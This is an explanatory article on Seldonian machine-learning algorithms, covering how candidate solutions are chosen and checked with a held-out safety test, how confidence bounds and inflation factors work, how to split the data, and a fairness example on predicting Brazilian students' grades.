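# When a learning system's main objective conflicts with its behavioural constraints, and how candidates are chosen to pass a held-out safety test

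## Objectives, constraints and the held-out safety test

A learning algorithm is a computer program that finds a rule from data, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The rule it returns is called a solution, written θ, and could be a fitted line, a classifier that sorts loan applications, a policy for dosing a drug, or a language model. The algorithm compares possible solutions by how well they do on a primary objective, written f. For a line that predicts grades, f might be accuracy, and for a chatbot it might be the helpfulness of the answers. The true f(θ) depends on every case the solution will ever be used on, so nobody knows it. The algorithm estimates it from a sample of past cases and returns the solution with the best estimate.

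People who deploy such systems often want to limit some harm as well. A behavioural constraint expresses this limit as g(θ) ≤ 0, where g measures the unwanted behaviour and positive values count as unsafe. If no more than 10% of a chatbot's answers may be harmful, then g is the true share of harmful answers minus 0.10. Like the true helpfulness, that share is unknown.

When improving the objective f worsens the constraint measure g, the highest-scoring solutions lie at or beyond the limit on g. A solution at the limit tends to look safer on the data used to find it than it really is. One remedy is to keep part of the data out of the search and use it only for a final safety test. This test protects against unsafe solutions, but it also rejects many safe ones, and a search that ignores the test will mostly produce solutions that fail it.

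### Aligned, conflicting and impossible requests

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes an invented hiring problem that shows that an objective and a constraint can relate in very different ways. A company wants to predict applicants' aptitude from a single number for résumé quality. Half the applicants are in group A and half in group B. Aptitude averages +1 in A and −1 in B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Résumé quality is aptitude plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm fits a straight line that predicts a new applicant's aptitude without information about their group. The objective is a low mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual aptitude. The line with the lowest error has a slope of 2/3 and a mean squared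 error of 0.67.

Suppose the company's only constraint is an error of at most 1. The objective and the constraint are then aligned, because any change to the line that lowers the error also moves it further inside the limit. A search that ignores the limit will end up well within it. Thomas and colleagues note that several earlier methods for learning policies were of this kind, since the only behaviour they guarded against was a fall in the primary objective.

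Suppose the company also requires fairness, meaning that the average prediction errors in groups A and B may differ by at most 0.1. The best line far exceeds that limit, with a gap of 0.67, because it underpredicts group A by a third of a point on average and overpredicts group B by as much. Thomas and colleagues fitted lines to 10,000 random samples of 1,000 applicants each and also found an average gap of 0.67 in favour of group B. More data would not help, because an infinite sample gives the same slope of 2/3. Minimising squared error shrinks predictions towards the overall average, which hurts the group above the average, even though neither group is a minority and the records are unbiased. The objective and the constraint conflict, but a slope of 0.95 brings the gap down to 0.1. It raises the squared error to about 0.91, still less than half the error of 2 that comes from ignoring the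 résumé and predicting the same for everyone.

If the average *prediction*, rather than the average error, has to be the same in both groups, the line must be flat, so the résumé has no effect on the prediction. If the company wants the gaps in average prediction and average error both to be within 0.1, no line works, because similar predictions require a slope of at most 0.05 and similar errors require a slope of at least 0.95. Thomas and colleagues think an algorithm should return no solution in that case.

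Calculating these slopes requires knowing the true distribution of applicants. The company has only 1,000 rows of data, so it may well not know whether its request can be met easily, only by doing worse on the main objective, or not at all.

### The trouble with penalty weights

The usual way to handle a limit is to subtract a penalty from the score. The algorithm maximises f(θ) minus λ times the unwanted behaviour, where the weight λ sets how much each unit of harm lowers the score. In the hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues tried a range of weights and found that the average gap drops below 0.1 only when λ is about 4.9 or higher. Two years earlier, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the *Science* paper, had described what happens when λ misses that value by a factor of two. At 2.45 the gap stays well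 above the limit, while at 9.8 it is small enough but the predictions are needlessly poor. Nobody could have worked out the value of 4.9 from the company's records. The researchers got it by averaging over 1,000 fresh data sets from a distribution they had made up.

The limit is much easier to choose than the weight. A gap of 0.1 is a tenth of a point of aptitude, so a manager can judge whether it is too large. The weight sets how much extra squared error to accept for a given reduction in unfairness, and the right value depends on how both respond to changes in the line on this problem.

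Sometimes no penalty weight gives the best solution that satisfies a constraint. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties and give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. If ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. For any weight c, that curve arches upward between its two ends, so its lowest point is always at one of the ends and never at π/6. Weights below 1 give x = π/2, where sin x = 1 breaks the limit. Weights above 1 give x = 0, which is as far inside the limit as possible but is the worst point for the objective.

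When a good penalty weight exists, finding it takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters at zero. It took seven runs with different weights to get close enough. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried twenty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The closest gave an accuracy of 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the solution violates the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare, hit the target with 15 of 20 settings and reached 84% accuracy. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a fixed weight that works, and they don't object to penalties for soft preferences, which have no sharp threshold.

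Adaptive weights deal with the choice of λ, but the algorithm still has to estimate g from a sample. A line can have a gap of zero among the 1,000 applicants on file and a large one among next year's. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint in training and break it on new data. Fixed penalties have the same problem. A method therefore also has to account for how far the sample may be off.

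### Constraining the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues built that account into the goal itself. In the 2017 preprint, and again in *Science* in 2019, they posed what they call a Seldonian optimisation problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*:

find an algorithm a that maximises f(a), subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data set, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns for it, and δ is the largest probability of an unsafe result that the user will accept, often 0.05. There can be several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The user specifies g and δ but doesn't need to know which solutions are safe. The algorithm's designer has to work that out, which makes sense if the user is a doctor or an admissions officer.

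The search runs over algorithms rather than individual solutions. Requiring a solution θ to be safe with probability 95% doesn't work, because a given θ either is safe or isn't, so its probability of being safe is 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. Accepting every solution that the data show to be safe with 95% confidence also fails, because a search through many solutions will find some that look safe by luck. Thomas and colleagues point out that with N solutions to choose from, the chance of ending up with an unsafe one can be as high as δN. In the worst case, twenty solutions at δ = 0.05 make an unsafe choice certain.

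The constraint applies to the algorithm, and the randomness comes from the data set. If the algorithm were run on many data sets of the same kind, no more than about 5% of the runs should end with an unsafe solution. The measure g can contain a probability of its own, which often causes confusion. For a tumour classifier, g(θ) ≤ 0 might mean that it calls a malignant tumour benign at most 0.1% of the time. Then δ limits how often training produces a classifier that exceeds that rate.

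An algorithm that satisfies the constraint is Seldonian. It is quasi-Seldonian if the guarantee relies on an approximation, such as treating an average as normally distributed. An algorithm can be either without being the best possible one for f, since finding the best is generally intractable.

When there are too few data to support any solution, the algorithm may return No Solution Found (NSF), which leaves the existing system in place. This outcome has to count as safe for the constraint to make sense, so g(NSF) ≤ 0. (The preprint had the sign reversed, which would have made every refusal a violation; the *Science* version corrected it.) An algorithm that always returns NSF is therefore Seldonian but useless, so f should give it a low score. In some settings there is no existing system to fall back on and someone still has to make a decision. Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework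 may not suit those settings.

### Split, select, test

The simplest design has three steps. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, where several of the Seldonian framework's inventors work, describes them and presents the design as one of many possible Seldonian algorithms.

1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data. In their regression algorithms Thomas and colleagues put 20% into the candidate data and 80% into the safety data.
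2. Use the candidate data to pick a single candidate solution, θ_c. This step is candidate selection.
3. Use the safety data to compute an upper confidence bound U on g(θ_c), a number that lies above the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Return θ_c if U ≤ 0, and NSF otherwise.

A search that considers only the main objective, f, often finds a candidate that fails the safety test. The UMass tutorial therefore limits the search to candidates it predicts will pass. The prediction uses the test's formula, with the mean and spread from the candidate data and the sample size of the safety data. When the objective and constraint conflict, this prediction is too optimistic, so the tutorial doubles the width of the confidence interval to compensate.

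There are two standard formulas for the bound. Each of the m cases in the safety data gives one measurement of g, and these measurements have mean ḡ and standard deviation s.

Student's t: U = ḡ + (s/√m) · t

Hoeffding's inequality: U = ḡ + b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

In the first formula, t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom; t is about 1.65 when δ = 0.05 and the sample is large. In the second, b is the difference between the largest and smallest values a measurement can take.

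The chatbot has a limit of 10% harmful answers, and 28 of the 400 answers in its safety set are harmful. A harmful answer counts as 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and a harmless one as −0.10, so b = 1. The harmful share is 7%, which makes ḡ = −0.03, and s is about 0.255. The t formula adds 0.021 to the average and gives U = −0.009, so the chatbot passes. Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.061 and gives U = +0.031, so the algorithm returns NSF on the same answers. If the harmful share stayed at 7%, the chatbot would need 1,665 answers to pass the Hoeffding test.

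Hoeffding's bound is more conservative because it holds for any distribution with a known range. The t bound is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, which is roughly true of large samples but can be very wrong for rare events. If the limit were lowered to 0.1% and none of the 400 answers were harmful, s would be zero, the t interval would have no width, and the chatbot would pass. Yet a chatbot with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would produce no harmful answers among 400 about 45% of the time, so it would pass far more often than the 5% the test is meant to allow. Hoeffding's bound avoids this error, but a chatbot would need about 1.5 million answers without a single harmful one to pass.

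Most working systems use the approximation. Researchers at UMass concentrate on quasi-Seldonian algorithms because they are more practical and need less data, and Thomas and colleagues point out that medical research relies on the same t-tests. But they insist that designers state their assumptions. For example, a designer should not call a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring it fit only for normally distributed data, because real data are never exactly normal.

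### Why any search will do

The guarantee holds however the search found its candidate, as long as the search didn't use the safety data. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

Fix the candidate data. The candidate θ_c is now one fixed solution, and the safety data are independent of it. The measurements on the safety data are therefore independent draws with mean g(θ_c), which is what the bound requires, so

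Pr(U < g(θ_c)) ≤ δ

A run that ends in NSF counts as safe, so the algorithm is unsafe only if it returns a solution with g(θ_c) > 0, which requires U ≤ 0. Together these conditions imply U < g(θ_c), which has probability at most δ, so the probability of returning an unsafe solution is also at most δ. This bound holds for every possible set of candidate data, so it also holds on average over all of them.

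The bound of δ holds however good or bad the search is, even if someone deliberately submits the most harmful model available. But the proof fails if the safety data influence the choice of θ_c in any way. This includes the seemingly harmless practice of trying a second candidate on the same safety data when the first one fails, because the candidate is then no longer fixed before the measurements come in.

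The proof also assumes that the safety data resemble the cases the solution will handle in use. This is a strong assumption for a chatbot. Chittepu and colleagues mention that harmful prompts may be rare in the data but common later, and that users may rephrase a request to avoid detection. Their guarantee holds only if the distribution of prompts is stable.

### Unsafe and returned, or unsafe given returned

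Suppose a search always picks a candidate whose true g is slightly above zero, which makes it unsafe. The 95% upper bound for such a candidate falls at or below zero about one time in twenty. If the algorithm is run 1,000 times, each time on a fresh data set, about 950 runs return NSF and about 50 return a solution, and all 50 solutions are unsafe.

The Seldonian constraint is still satisfied, since 50 in 1,000 is 5%. It limits the probability that a run returns a solution *and* the solution is unsafe, but not the probability that a solution is unsafe *given* that the algorithm returned it, which is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a model passed its safety test. All 50 solutions that passed here were unsafe, so it would be wrong to read a pass as "95% likely to be safe".

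*Conformal Policy Control*, a 2026 paper on a related kind of guarantee, makes this easy mistake when it describes Seldonian algorithms as ensuring that the "deployed policy" meets its constraints with probability at least 1 − δ.

That is correct if the old policy, which stays in use after NSF, counts as deployed and safe, but not if the claim covers only newly returned policies. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring industrial images, describes the guarantee from its own held-out test more carefully, as "a repeated-sampling statement, not a posterior probability" that a particular image is safe.

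The same two quantities arise in ordinary experiments. The significance level is the probability that a test reports an effect when there is none. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) remarks that experimenters probably care more about the reverse, the probability that there is no effect when the test has reported one, and that significance tests do not control it.

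The gap between the two depends on how often the search finds a safe candidate. In the table below, unsafe candidates are just over the limit and pass the test 5% of the time, while safe ones pass 80%. The last column is an upper bound calculated only from the share of runs that return a solution.

| Unsafe candidates in 1,000 runs | Unsafe solutions returned | Safe solutions returned | Unsafe share of returned solutions | Ceiling from the pass rate |
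|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% | 37% |
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 720 | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The ceiling comes from *Significance level and positivity bias* (2014), which derives it for false positives among published results, and it carries over directly. Let η be the share of runs with an unsafe candidate and r the share of runs that return something. Unsafe candidates pass at most a fraction δ of the time, so at most ηδ of all runs return an unsafe solution. Safe candidates pass at most always, so r ≤ ηδ + (1 − η), and therefore η ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − δ). Dividing ηδ by r gives

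unsafe share of returned solutions ≤ δ(1 − r) / (r(1 − δ))

At r = δ the ceiling is 100%, so a pass from an algorithm that returns something only one time in twenty may be no evidence of safety. At r = 0.9 the ceiling is about 0.6%. A user who runs the algorithm once does not observe r and has to estimate it from repeated trials or from knowledge of the search.

All four rows use the same safety test and the same δ, and differ only in candidate selection. When the objective conflicts with the constraint, the solutions that score best on f lie at the constraint's limit, so a careless search tends towards the top row.

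## A regression problem in which accuracy is the unsafe direction

*Simple Problem*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is small enough to show exactly how a search produces candidates that fail the safety test. The task is to find a straight line that predicts a number Y from a number X, where X has a standard normal distribution and Y equals X plus standard normal noise. The primary objective is a low mean squared error (MSE). Two behavioural constraints, each with δ = 0.1, require the MSE to be at most 2.0 (g₁ = MSE − 2.0) and at least 1.25 (g₂ = 1.25 − MSE).

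The lower limit on error is there to create a conflict with the objective, not because anyone wants predictions to be worse than necessary. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, written for a later software toolkit, reuses the problem. It admits that the constraint is contrived but defends it as a model of the common case in which safety or fairness conflicts with the objective.

The algorithm sees only data, but anyone who knows where the data come from can calculate the true MSE of any line:

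MSE = 1 + intercept² + (slope − 1)²

The 1 comes from the noise, which no line can predict. The most accurate line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so its MSE is 1, which is 0.25 below the lower limit. If we plot intercept against slope, the safe lines form a ring around this point, with an inner radius of 0.5 and an outer radius of 1. Improving a line's accuracy moves it closer to the unsafe region inside the ring.

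UMass Amherst adds the two values of δ and concludes that both constraints hold together with probability at least 0.8. The probability is actually at least 0.9, because no line can have an MSE both below 1.25 and above 2.0. An unsafe candidate therefore breaks only one of the limits, and the test for that limit passes it at most 10% of the time.

### Three ways to choose the candidate

The example program in UMass Amherst's *Coding Environment Setup* generates 5,000 points. The code in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* puts 40% of them (n_c = 2,000) into the candidate data and 60% (n_s = 3,000) into the safety data. The safety test uses the Student's t bound, with t about 1.28 at δ = 0.1.

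The simplest search ignores the constraints and picks the line with the lowest MSE on the candidate data. This line is very close to the best one and has a true MSE of about 1.00. To pass the safety test, it would need a measured MSE of about 1.28 on the safety data, which is 11 standard errors above its true value, so the algorithm would almost always return No Solution Found (NSF).

The second search considers only lines that it predicts will pass:

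ḡ_c + (s_c/√n_s) · t ≤ 0

Here ḡ_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation of g on the candidate data, and n_s is the size of the safety set. For lines near the lower limit, the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the interval adds about 0.04. The search therefore returns a line with an MSE of about 1.29 on the candidate data.

Because this prediction is over-confident when the objective and the constraints conflict, the third search doubles the interval, which UMass call a "hack":

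ḡ_c + 2 · (s_c/√n_s) · t ≤ 0

The safety test still uses the single interval. The search now requires an MSE of at least about 1.34 on the candidate data, while the test requires only about 1.29 on the safety data, so a candidate can still pass if its MSE is slightly lower on the safety data.

Without the lower limit, the only constraint would be an MSE of at most 2.0. The most accurate line would then pass by more than 35 standard errors, and the simplest search would do as well as the other two.

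### Searching with a barrier

The search for the line uses a method named Powell after its inventor. It is a black-box method, meaning that it tries out values and looks at the resulting scores without needing a formula for how the score changes. Powell's method doesn't handle constraints, so UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection* builds them into the score with a barrier function. A line that should pass both tests gets its ordinary score, which is minus its MSE. Any other line gets

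−100,000 − (the sum of the predicted bounds that are above zero)

The constant only has to be low enough that no failing line can outscore a passing one. The sum guides the search, which starts from the ordinary least-squares line, where every nearby line fails. If all failing lines scored exactly −100,000, the scores would give the search no direction towards the passing lines. With the sum included, the starting line scores about −100,000.32, and a line with an MSE of 1.25 scores about −100,000.08. The score keeps improving until the search reaches the edge of the lines that should pass, where it jumps to about −1.34. Beyond the edge the score falls again because the MSE is rising, so the highest score is right at the edge.

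Thomas and colleagues used a similar device in their 2017 regression algorithms, with a less arbitrary constant. They set the barrier to the square of the largest possible prediction error, which no line's MSE can exceed.

With the random seed in the example, the program prints a solution of (0.584, 1.056). The problem statement lists the slope first, but the code lists the intercept first, so the line has an intercept of 0.584 and a slope of 1.056. Its true MSE is

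1 + 0.584² + 0.056² ≈ 1.345

which is inside the limits. (With the numbers the other way round, the MSE would be 2.29 and the line would be unsafe.) The result is also close to the 1.34 at which the doubled interval should make the search stop. A line with this MSE would pass about 94% of safety tests on fresh samples of 3,000 points. That figure is for one lucky line, however. The search doesn't always find one as far from the limit.

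### A thousand runs at each data size

UMass Amherst's *Plotting* runs the algorithm 1,000 times at each of twelve data sizes, from 32 to 65,536 points, to measure its average behaviour. It compares the algorithm with ordinary least squares, which always returns a line and frequently breaks the lower limit.

With very few points the algorithm returned nothing, because the doubled interval was too wide to fit both between the lower limit and the measured MSE and between the measured MSE and the upper limit. At 400 points, only lines with a measured MSE between about 1.60 and 1.65 satisfy both predictions, so the lines returned from small data sets had an MSE near the middle of the allowed range. With more data, the intervals shrank and the MSE fell towards 1.25.

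The algorithm also met the safety requirement, which allowed up to 10% of runs to return an unsafe line. The highest rate at any data size tested was 0.5%.

The share of runs that returned a solution rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 80%. This is odd because a safe line with an MSE of, say, 1.5 would pass almost every time with 65,536 points, yet about one run in five still returned no solution.

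### Chance at the edge

This happens because the search uses every extra data point to move closer to the limit, instead of picking a line with an MSE of 1.5. The candidate is therefore always about the same number of standard errors from the limit, which gives an approximate formula for the chance of passing.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurements of g, and let w = tσ/√n_s be the width that the safety test adds. Let c be the inflation factor, the number by which the search multiplies that width. The objective pushes the candidate to the edge of what the search allows, so its measured mean on the candidate data is

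ḡ_c = −cw

This measurement differs from the true g(θ_c) for two reasons. The candidate data contain random noise e_c, with a standard error of σ/√n_c. The search may also have favoured this candidate because its measurement was too low, which is selection optimism; call the average amount b (unrelated to the range b in Hoeffding's inequality). Then ḡ_c = g(θ_c) − b + e_c, and so

g(θ_c) = −cw + b − e_c

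The safety data give a new measurement, ḡ_s = g(θ_c) + e_s, whose noise e_s has a standard error of σ/√n_s. The candidate passes if ḡ_s + w ≤ 0. Inserting the expression for g(θ_c) and rearranging gives

e_s − e_c ≤ (c − 1)w − b

The two noises are independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(1/n_s + 1/n_c). If it is roughly normal, then

Pr(pass) ≈ Φ( ((c − 1)w − b) / (σ√(1/n_s + 1/n_c)) )

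where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose for now that there is no selection optimism, so b = 0. At c = 1 the numerator is zero and the chance of passing is 50%, whatever the values of δ and σ and however large the data set. The prediction is right on average, but the search has left no margin, so the candidate fails whenever the safety data are even slightly less favourable than the candidate data, which happens half the time.

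For other values of c, the formula with b = 0 simplifies to

Pr(pass) ≈ Φ( (c − 1)t / √(1 + n_s/n_c) )

At c = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 88% when the data are split equally between candidate and safety data, and 77% when the split is 20/80. The result depends on how the data are split but not on the total amount. For the tutorial's settings (c = 2, δ = 0.1 and a 40/60 split), the formula gives 79%, and the experiment levelled off at about 80%.

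The UMass researchers suspect that the over-confidence comes from overfitting, where the search fits accidental features of the candidate data. In this problem, however, chance is enough to explain the failures. The close match with b = 0 suggests that overfitting adds very little when the search adjusts only an intercept and a slope.

Researchers at UMass Amherst call an algorithm consistent if its chance of returning a solution approaches 100% as the data grow, provided that some solution is strictly inside all the limits. They have proved that a similar algorithm is consistent but don't know whether the one in the tutorial is. The formula suggests that it isn't, because with a fixed c and a conflicting objective, the chance of passing doesn't rise as the data grow. If c instead grew slowly with the amount of data, for example with its logarithm, the algorithm should be consistent, since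 the chance of passing would approach 100% while the margin cw still shrank to zero.

The approximation assumes that σ is the same for all lines near the edge and that the search reaches that edge. It also covers only one binding constraint, so it doesn't apply to small data sets, where both limits matter at once.

### Optimism from choosing among many

Unlike chance error, selection optimism consistently makes the chosen candidate look safer than it is. Suppose 100 candidates are equally safe and each has an independent measurement error, so that some look safer than they are and others less safe. The lowest of the 100 sample means will be about 2.5 standard errors below the true value on average, so a search that prefers candidates that look safe will start with an error of that size. The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard errors for 10 to 3.2 for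 1,000.

At c = 2 and δ = 0.05, an optimism of 2.5 standard errors lowers the formula's chance of passing from 88% to roughly 27% for equal halves, and from 77% to roughly 7% for a 20/80 split. The drop is steeper for the 20/80 split because the search measures g on a smaller sample, so its standard error is larger. Raising the chance of passing back to 50% would require a c of about 2.5 for equal halves and 4 for the 20/80 split.

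Real candidates are rarely independent. Two similar lines make nearly the same errors on the same 2,000 points, so if one looks too safe, the other usually does too, and choosing between them adds little optimism. If the measurements of the 100 candidates had a correlation of 0.9, the optimism would be about 0.8 standard errors instead of 2.5. But a search that can adjust millions of parameters has far more room to find a candidate that fits the noise in its sample.

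Selection optimism can occur without a conflict between objective and constraint. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, described an earlier algorithm for learning policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. Their only safety requirement was a minimum level of performance, so the objective and the constraint were aligned. The search predicted the test's bound using the size of the test set, with no inflation. They found that this worked well with plenty of data, but with little data the search tended to find a policy that looked excellent and seemed certain to pass, then failed. Chance variation near the passing threshold can't explain this, because the policy appeared to be far above the threshold. They therefore limited how far the new policy could move from the old one, and used cross-validation to set the limit.

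The same effect is why separate safety data are needed at all. Without them, a rule that accepts any solution that looks safe can fail with a probability as high as what Thomas and colleagues write as min(1, δ|Θ|), where |Θ| is the number of solutions. Suppose that every solution is unsafe and that each has a probability δ of looking safe on the data. The rule fails if at least one of them looks safe. By Boole's inequality, the probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, δ|Θ|. It equals the sum if no data set makes two solutions look safe at once. With two policies, as the 2015 paper had already pointed out, the error rate can be as large as 2δ.

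This is a worst case. If the errors of the twenty solutions in the earlier example were independent, the probability would be 64% rather than 100%. For straight lines |Θ| is infinite, so the formula gives 1 and offers no protection. The actual risk is lower because neighbouring lines share most of their errors, but a designer usually can't tell how much lower.

With a separate safety test, the search still makes all these comparisons, but only on the candidate data. A candidate that looked safe by luck usually fails on the fresh safety data, so the algorithm returns NSF instead of an unsafe solution. The algorithm can test several candidates on the safety data if it divides δ among them, which makes each test stricter.

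### What a larger factor costs

A larger c makes the candidate more likely to pass, but it also moves the candidate further from the limit, which worsens its score on the objective. The table shows the approximation for the tutorial problem with 5,000 points and no selection optimism. The lowest MSE a safe line can have is 1.25.

| Inflation factor c | Average MSE of the candidate | Chance of passing | Share of candidates that are unsafe |
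|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 50% | 15% |
| √2 | 1.31 | 63% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.34 | 79% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.43 | 99% | below 0.01% |

The last column matters because the safety test only limits the chance that an unsafe candidate passes. If 15% of candidates are unsafe and at most 10% of those pass, up to 1.5% of all runs return an unsafe line. At c = 2, this upper limit is below 0.2%. Inflation therefore improves safety as well as the return rate, although the 10% guarantee holds without it.

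The best factor depends on what happens after NSF. If the existing system predicts the average for everyone, its MSE is 2.0, so keeping it after a failed test adds a lot of error. If we count the existing system's error whenever the test fails, the expected MSE is about 1.65 at c = 1, 1.47 at c = 2, 1.41 at c = 3 and 1.43 at c = 4, so a factor of about 3 is best. If the existing system has an MSE of 1.45, a failed test adds less error, and c = 2 does slightly better than c = 1 or c = 3. With more data, a large factor reduces accuracy less, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

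A search that stops before it reaches the edge has the same effect as a larger c. In the toolkit's version of the problem, Seldonian ML uses gradient descent, with 400 of the 1,000 points as candidate data. In its example run, the line had an MSE of 1.56 on the candidate data and 1.61 on the safety data. Doubling the interval would have required only about 1.48 on the candidate data, so the search stopped as if c had been about 2.7. The line passed the safety test easily, but its true MSE works out at 1.71, well above the 1.25 that was possible.

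### Where the factor of two comes from

The 2017 preprint already contains the doubled t interval. Thomas and colleagues don't derive the factor of 2. They explain only that the prediction should err on the high side, because too low a prediction can cause frequent NSF results when the algorithm could have safely returned a solution.

The preprint uses a different factor for the version of the algorithm that tests with Hoeffding's inequality. Its prediction leaves out the 2 under the root in the test's formula, which makes the interval wider by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. That may be enough, because Hoeffding's interval is often much wider than the actual noise, so even a modest percentage increase adds a large margin. In the 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues, the prediction includes the 2, exactly as in the test, so it no longer widens the interval, although the caption still describes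 it as conservative.

The fairness algorithms pair each applicant from group A with one from group B and measure the difference between the two prediction errors. A safety set of n_s applicants, half from each group, therefore gives only n_s/2 measurements. The test uses n_s/2, but the printed prediction uses n_s. If the printed formula is taken literally, this mismatch exactly cancels the preprint's factor of √2, reduces the doubled t interval to 1.41 times the width of the test's, and leaves the 2019 Hoeffding prediction narrower than the test's interval, with c at about 0.71.

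At any c below 1, a candidate at the edge should fail more often than it passes. Yet when Thomas and colleagues tested the hiring problem, the Hoeffding version returned a solution more than half the time once it had about 300,000 applicants, and the t version did so with about 10,000. The experiments therefore probably used a different formula from the one in the supplement. An error like this doesn't affect the guarantee, which depends only on the safety test, but anyone who copies the printed formula may get far more NSF results than necessary.

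No principled rule for c appears in any of this work. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* lists the doubling among the field's open problems and asks for a better method of predicting the test's outcome, perhaps one that is itself correct with high confidence. The pass formula suggests what such a rule might look like. To pass with a chosen probability, the search needs

c = 1 + ( b + z · σ√(1/n_s + 1/n_c) ) / w

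where z is the matching normal quantile, for example 1.64 for 95%. In the tutorial problem with b = 0, that gives c ≈ 3. The part that deals with chance needs only quantities that the designer already has. The optimism b is harder, because it depends on how many different solutions the search could reach and how strongly their errors are related. A designer could estimate it by setting aside some of the candidate data and checking how much g rises there after a trial search. Chittepu and colleagues, in their work on language models, use an inflation with two parts.

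### How to split the data

The tutorial's 40/60 split is no better justified than the doubling, and UMass Amherst calls the split arbitrary. The 2015 paper and the 2017 and 2019 regression algorithms all use 20/80, also without deriving it.

More safety data narrow the test's interval, so a candidate can be closer to the limit and still pass. More candidate data improve the search's estimates of f and g, so its predictions are more reliable. The approximation shows how these effects balance for g. The table below is for the tutorial problem with 5,000 points and a standard deviation of 1.8. Its last two columns give the distance from the limit, in units of MSE, that the search must aim for so that the candidate passes 90% of the time.

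| Share of data in the safety set | Chance of passing at c = 2, no optimism | Distance for a 90% chance, no optimism | Distance for a 90% chance, optimism of 2.5 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 84% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 79% | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The chance of passing at c = 2 is a poor guide to splitting the data. It is highest for the smallest safety set only because doubling a wide interval gives a large margin, which reduces accuracy. The distances are a fairer comparison. Without selection optimism, the best share for the safety set is a little over 60%, so the tutorial's arbitrary choice is nearly ideal, and anything from 50% to 70% is almost as good. With strong optimism, the best share drops to between 40% and 50%, and the 80% used by the published algorithms is much worse. These figures understate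 the value of candidate data because they ignore the benefit of a better estimate of f. That benefit is tiny for a line with two parameters, but for a large model it could determine the best split.

Researchers at UMass Amherst suggest treating the split between search data and safety data as a stopping problem. The search would start with a small sample and keep drawing points from the safety set until improving the candidate no longer justified widening the confidence interval in the safety test. Points used in the search can't be returned to the safety set.

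After a failed test, UMass Amherst also require an entirely new safety set for the next run. They mention two statistical tools that might allow some reuse of the old data. Confidence sequences are bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them as data arrive, and a reusable holdout limits how much each test reveals about the data. Neither is part of the tutorial's algorithm, so a user who expects to collect data slowly has good reason to choose a larger c at the first attempt.

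## Predicting student grades under fairness constraints

The tutorial's data and constraint are both invented. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues tested the same design on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, with constraints that a university might want. Each record holds a student's scores on nine entrance exams, their gender (male or female) and their average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. The data were first used to evaluate Brazil's quota system, according to the 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues.

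### Equal average errors for women and men

The algorithms had to predict the grade average from the exam scores alone, without access to the student's gender. The primary objective was a low MSE. As in the hiring problem, the behavioural constraint was that the average prediction errors for women and men could differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

| Method | Gap between women's and men's average errors |
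|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a fairness penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods at the top predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, which suggests that women got better grades than men with similar exam scores. The neural network and the random forest (which averages many decision trees) did hardly better than a linear fit, so using a more flexible model doesn't fix the problem. A gap of 0.27 on a four-point scale is larger than it sounds because most grades cluster near the top, and Thomas and colleagues consider it massive discrimination.

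The quasi-Seldonian versions had a "slightly higher" MSE than the standard methods. Thomas and colleagues show MSE only in a bar chart, without figures, so the exact increase is unclear. They also warn that an average error near zero for both women and men is often misread as greater accuracy, when errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that isn't given gender as an input can only close the gap in average error by giving more weight to exams on which women and men score differently, which makes its predictions worse for many individual students.

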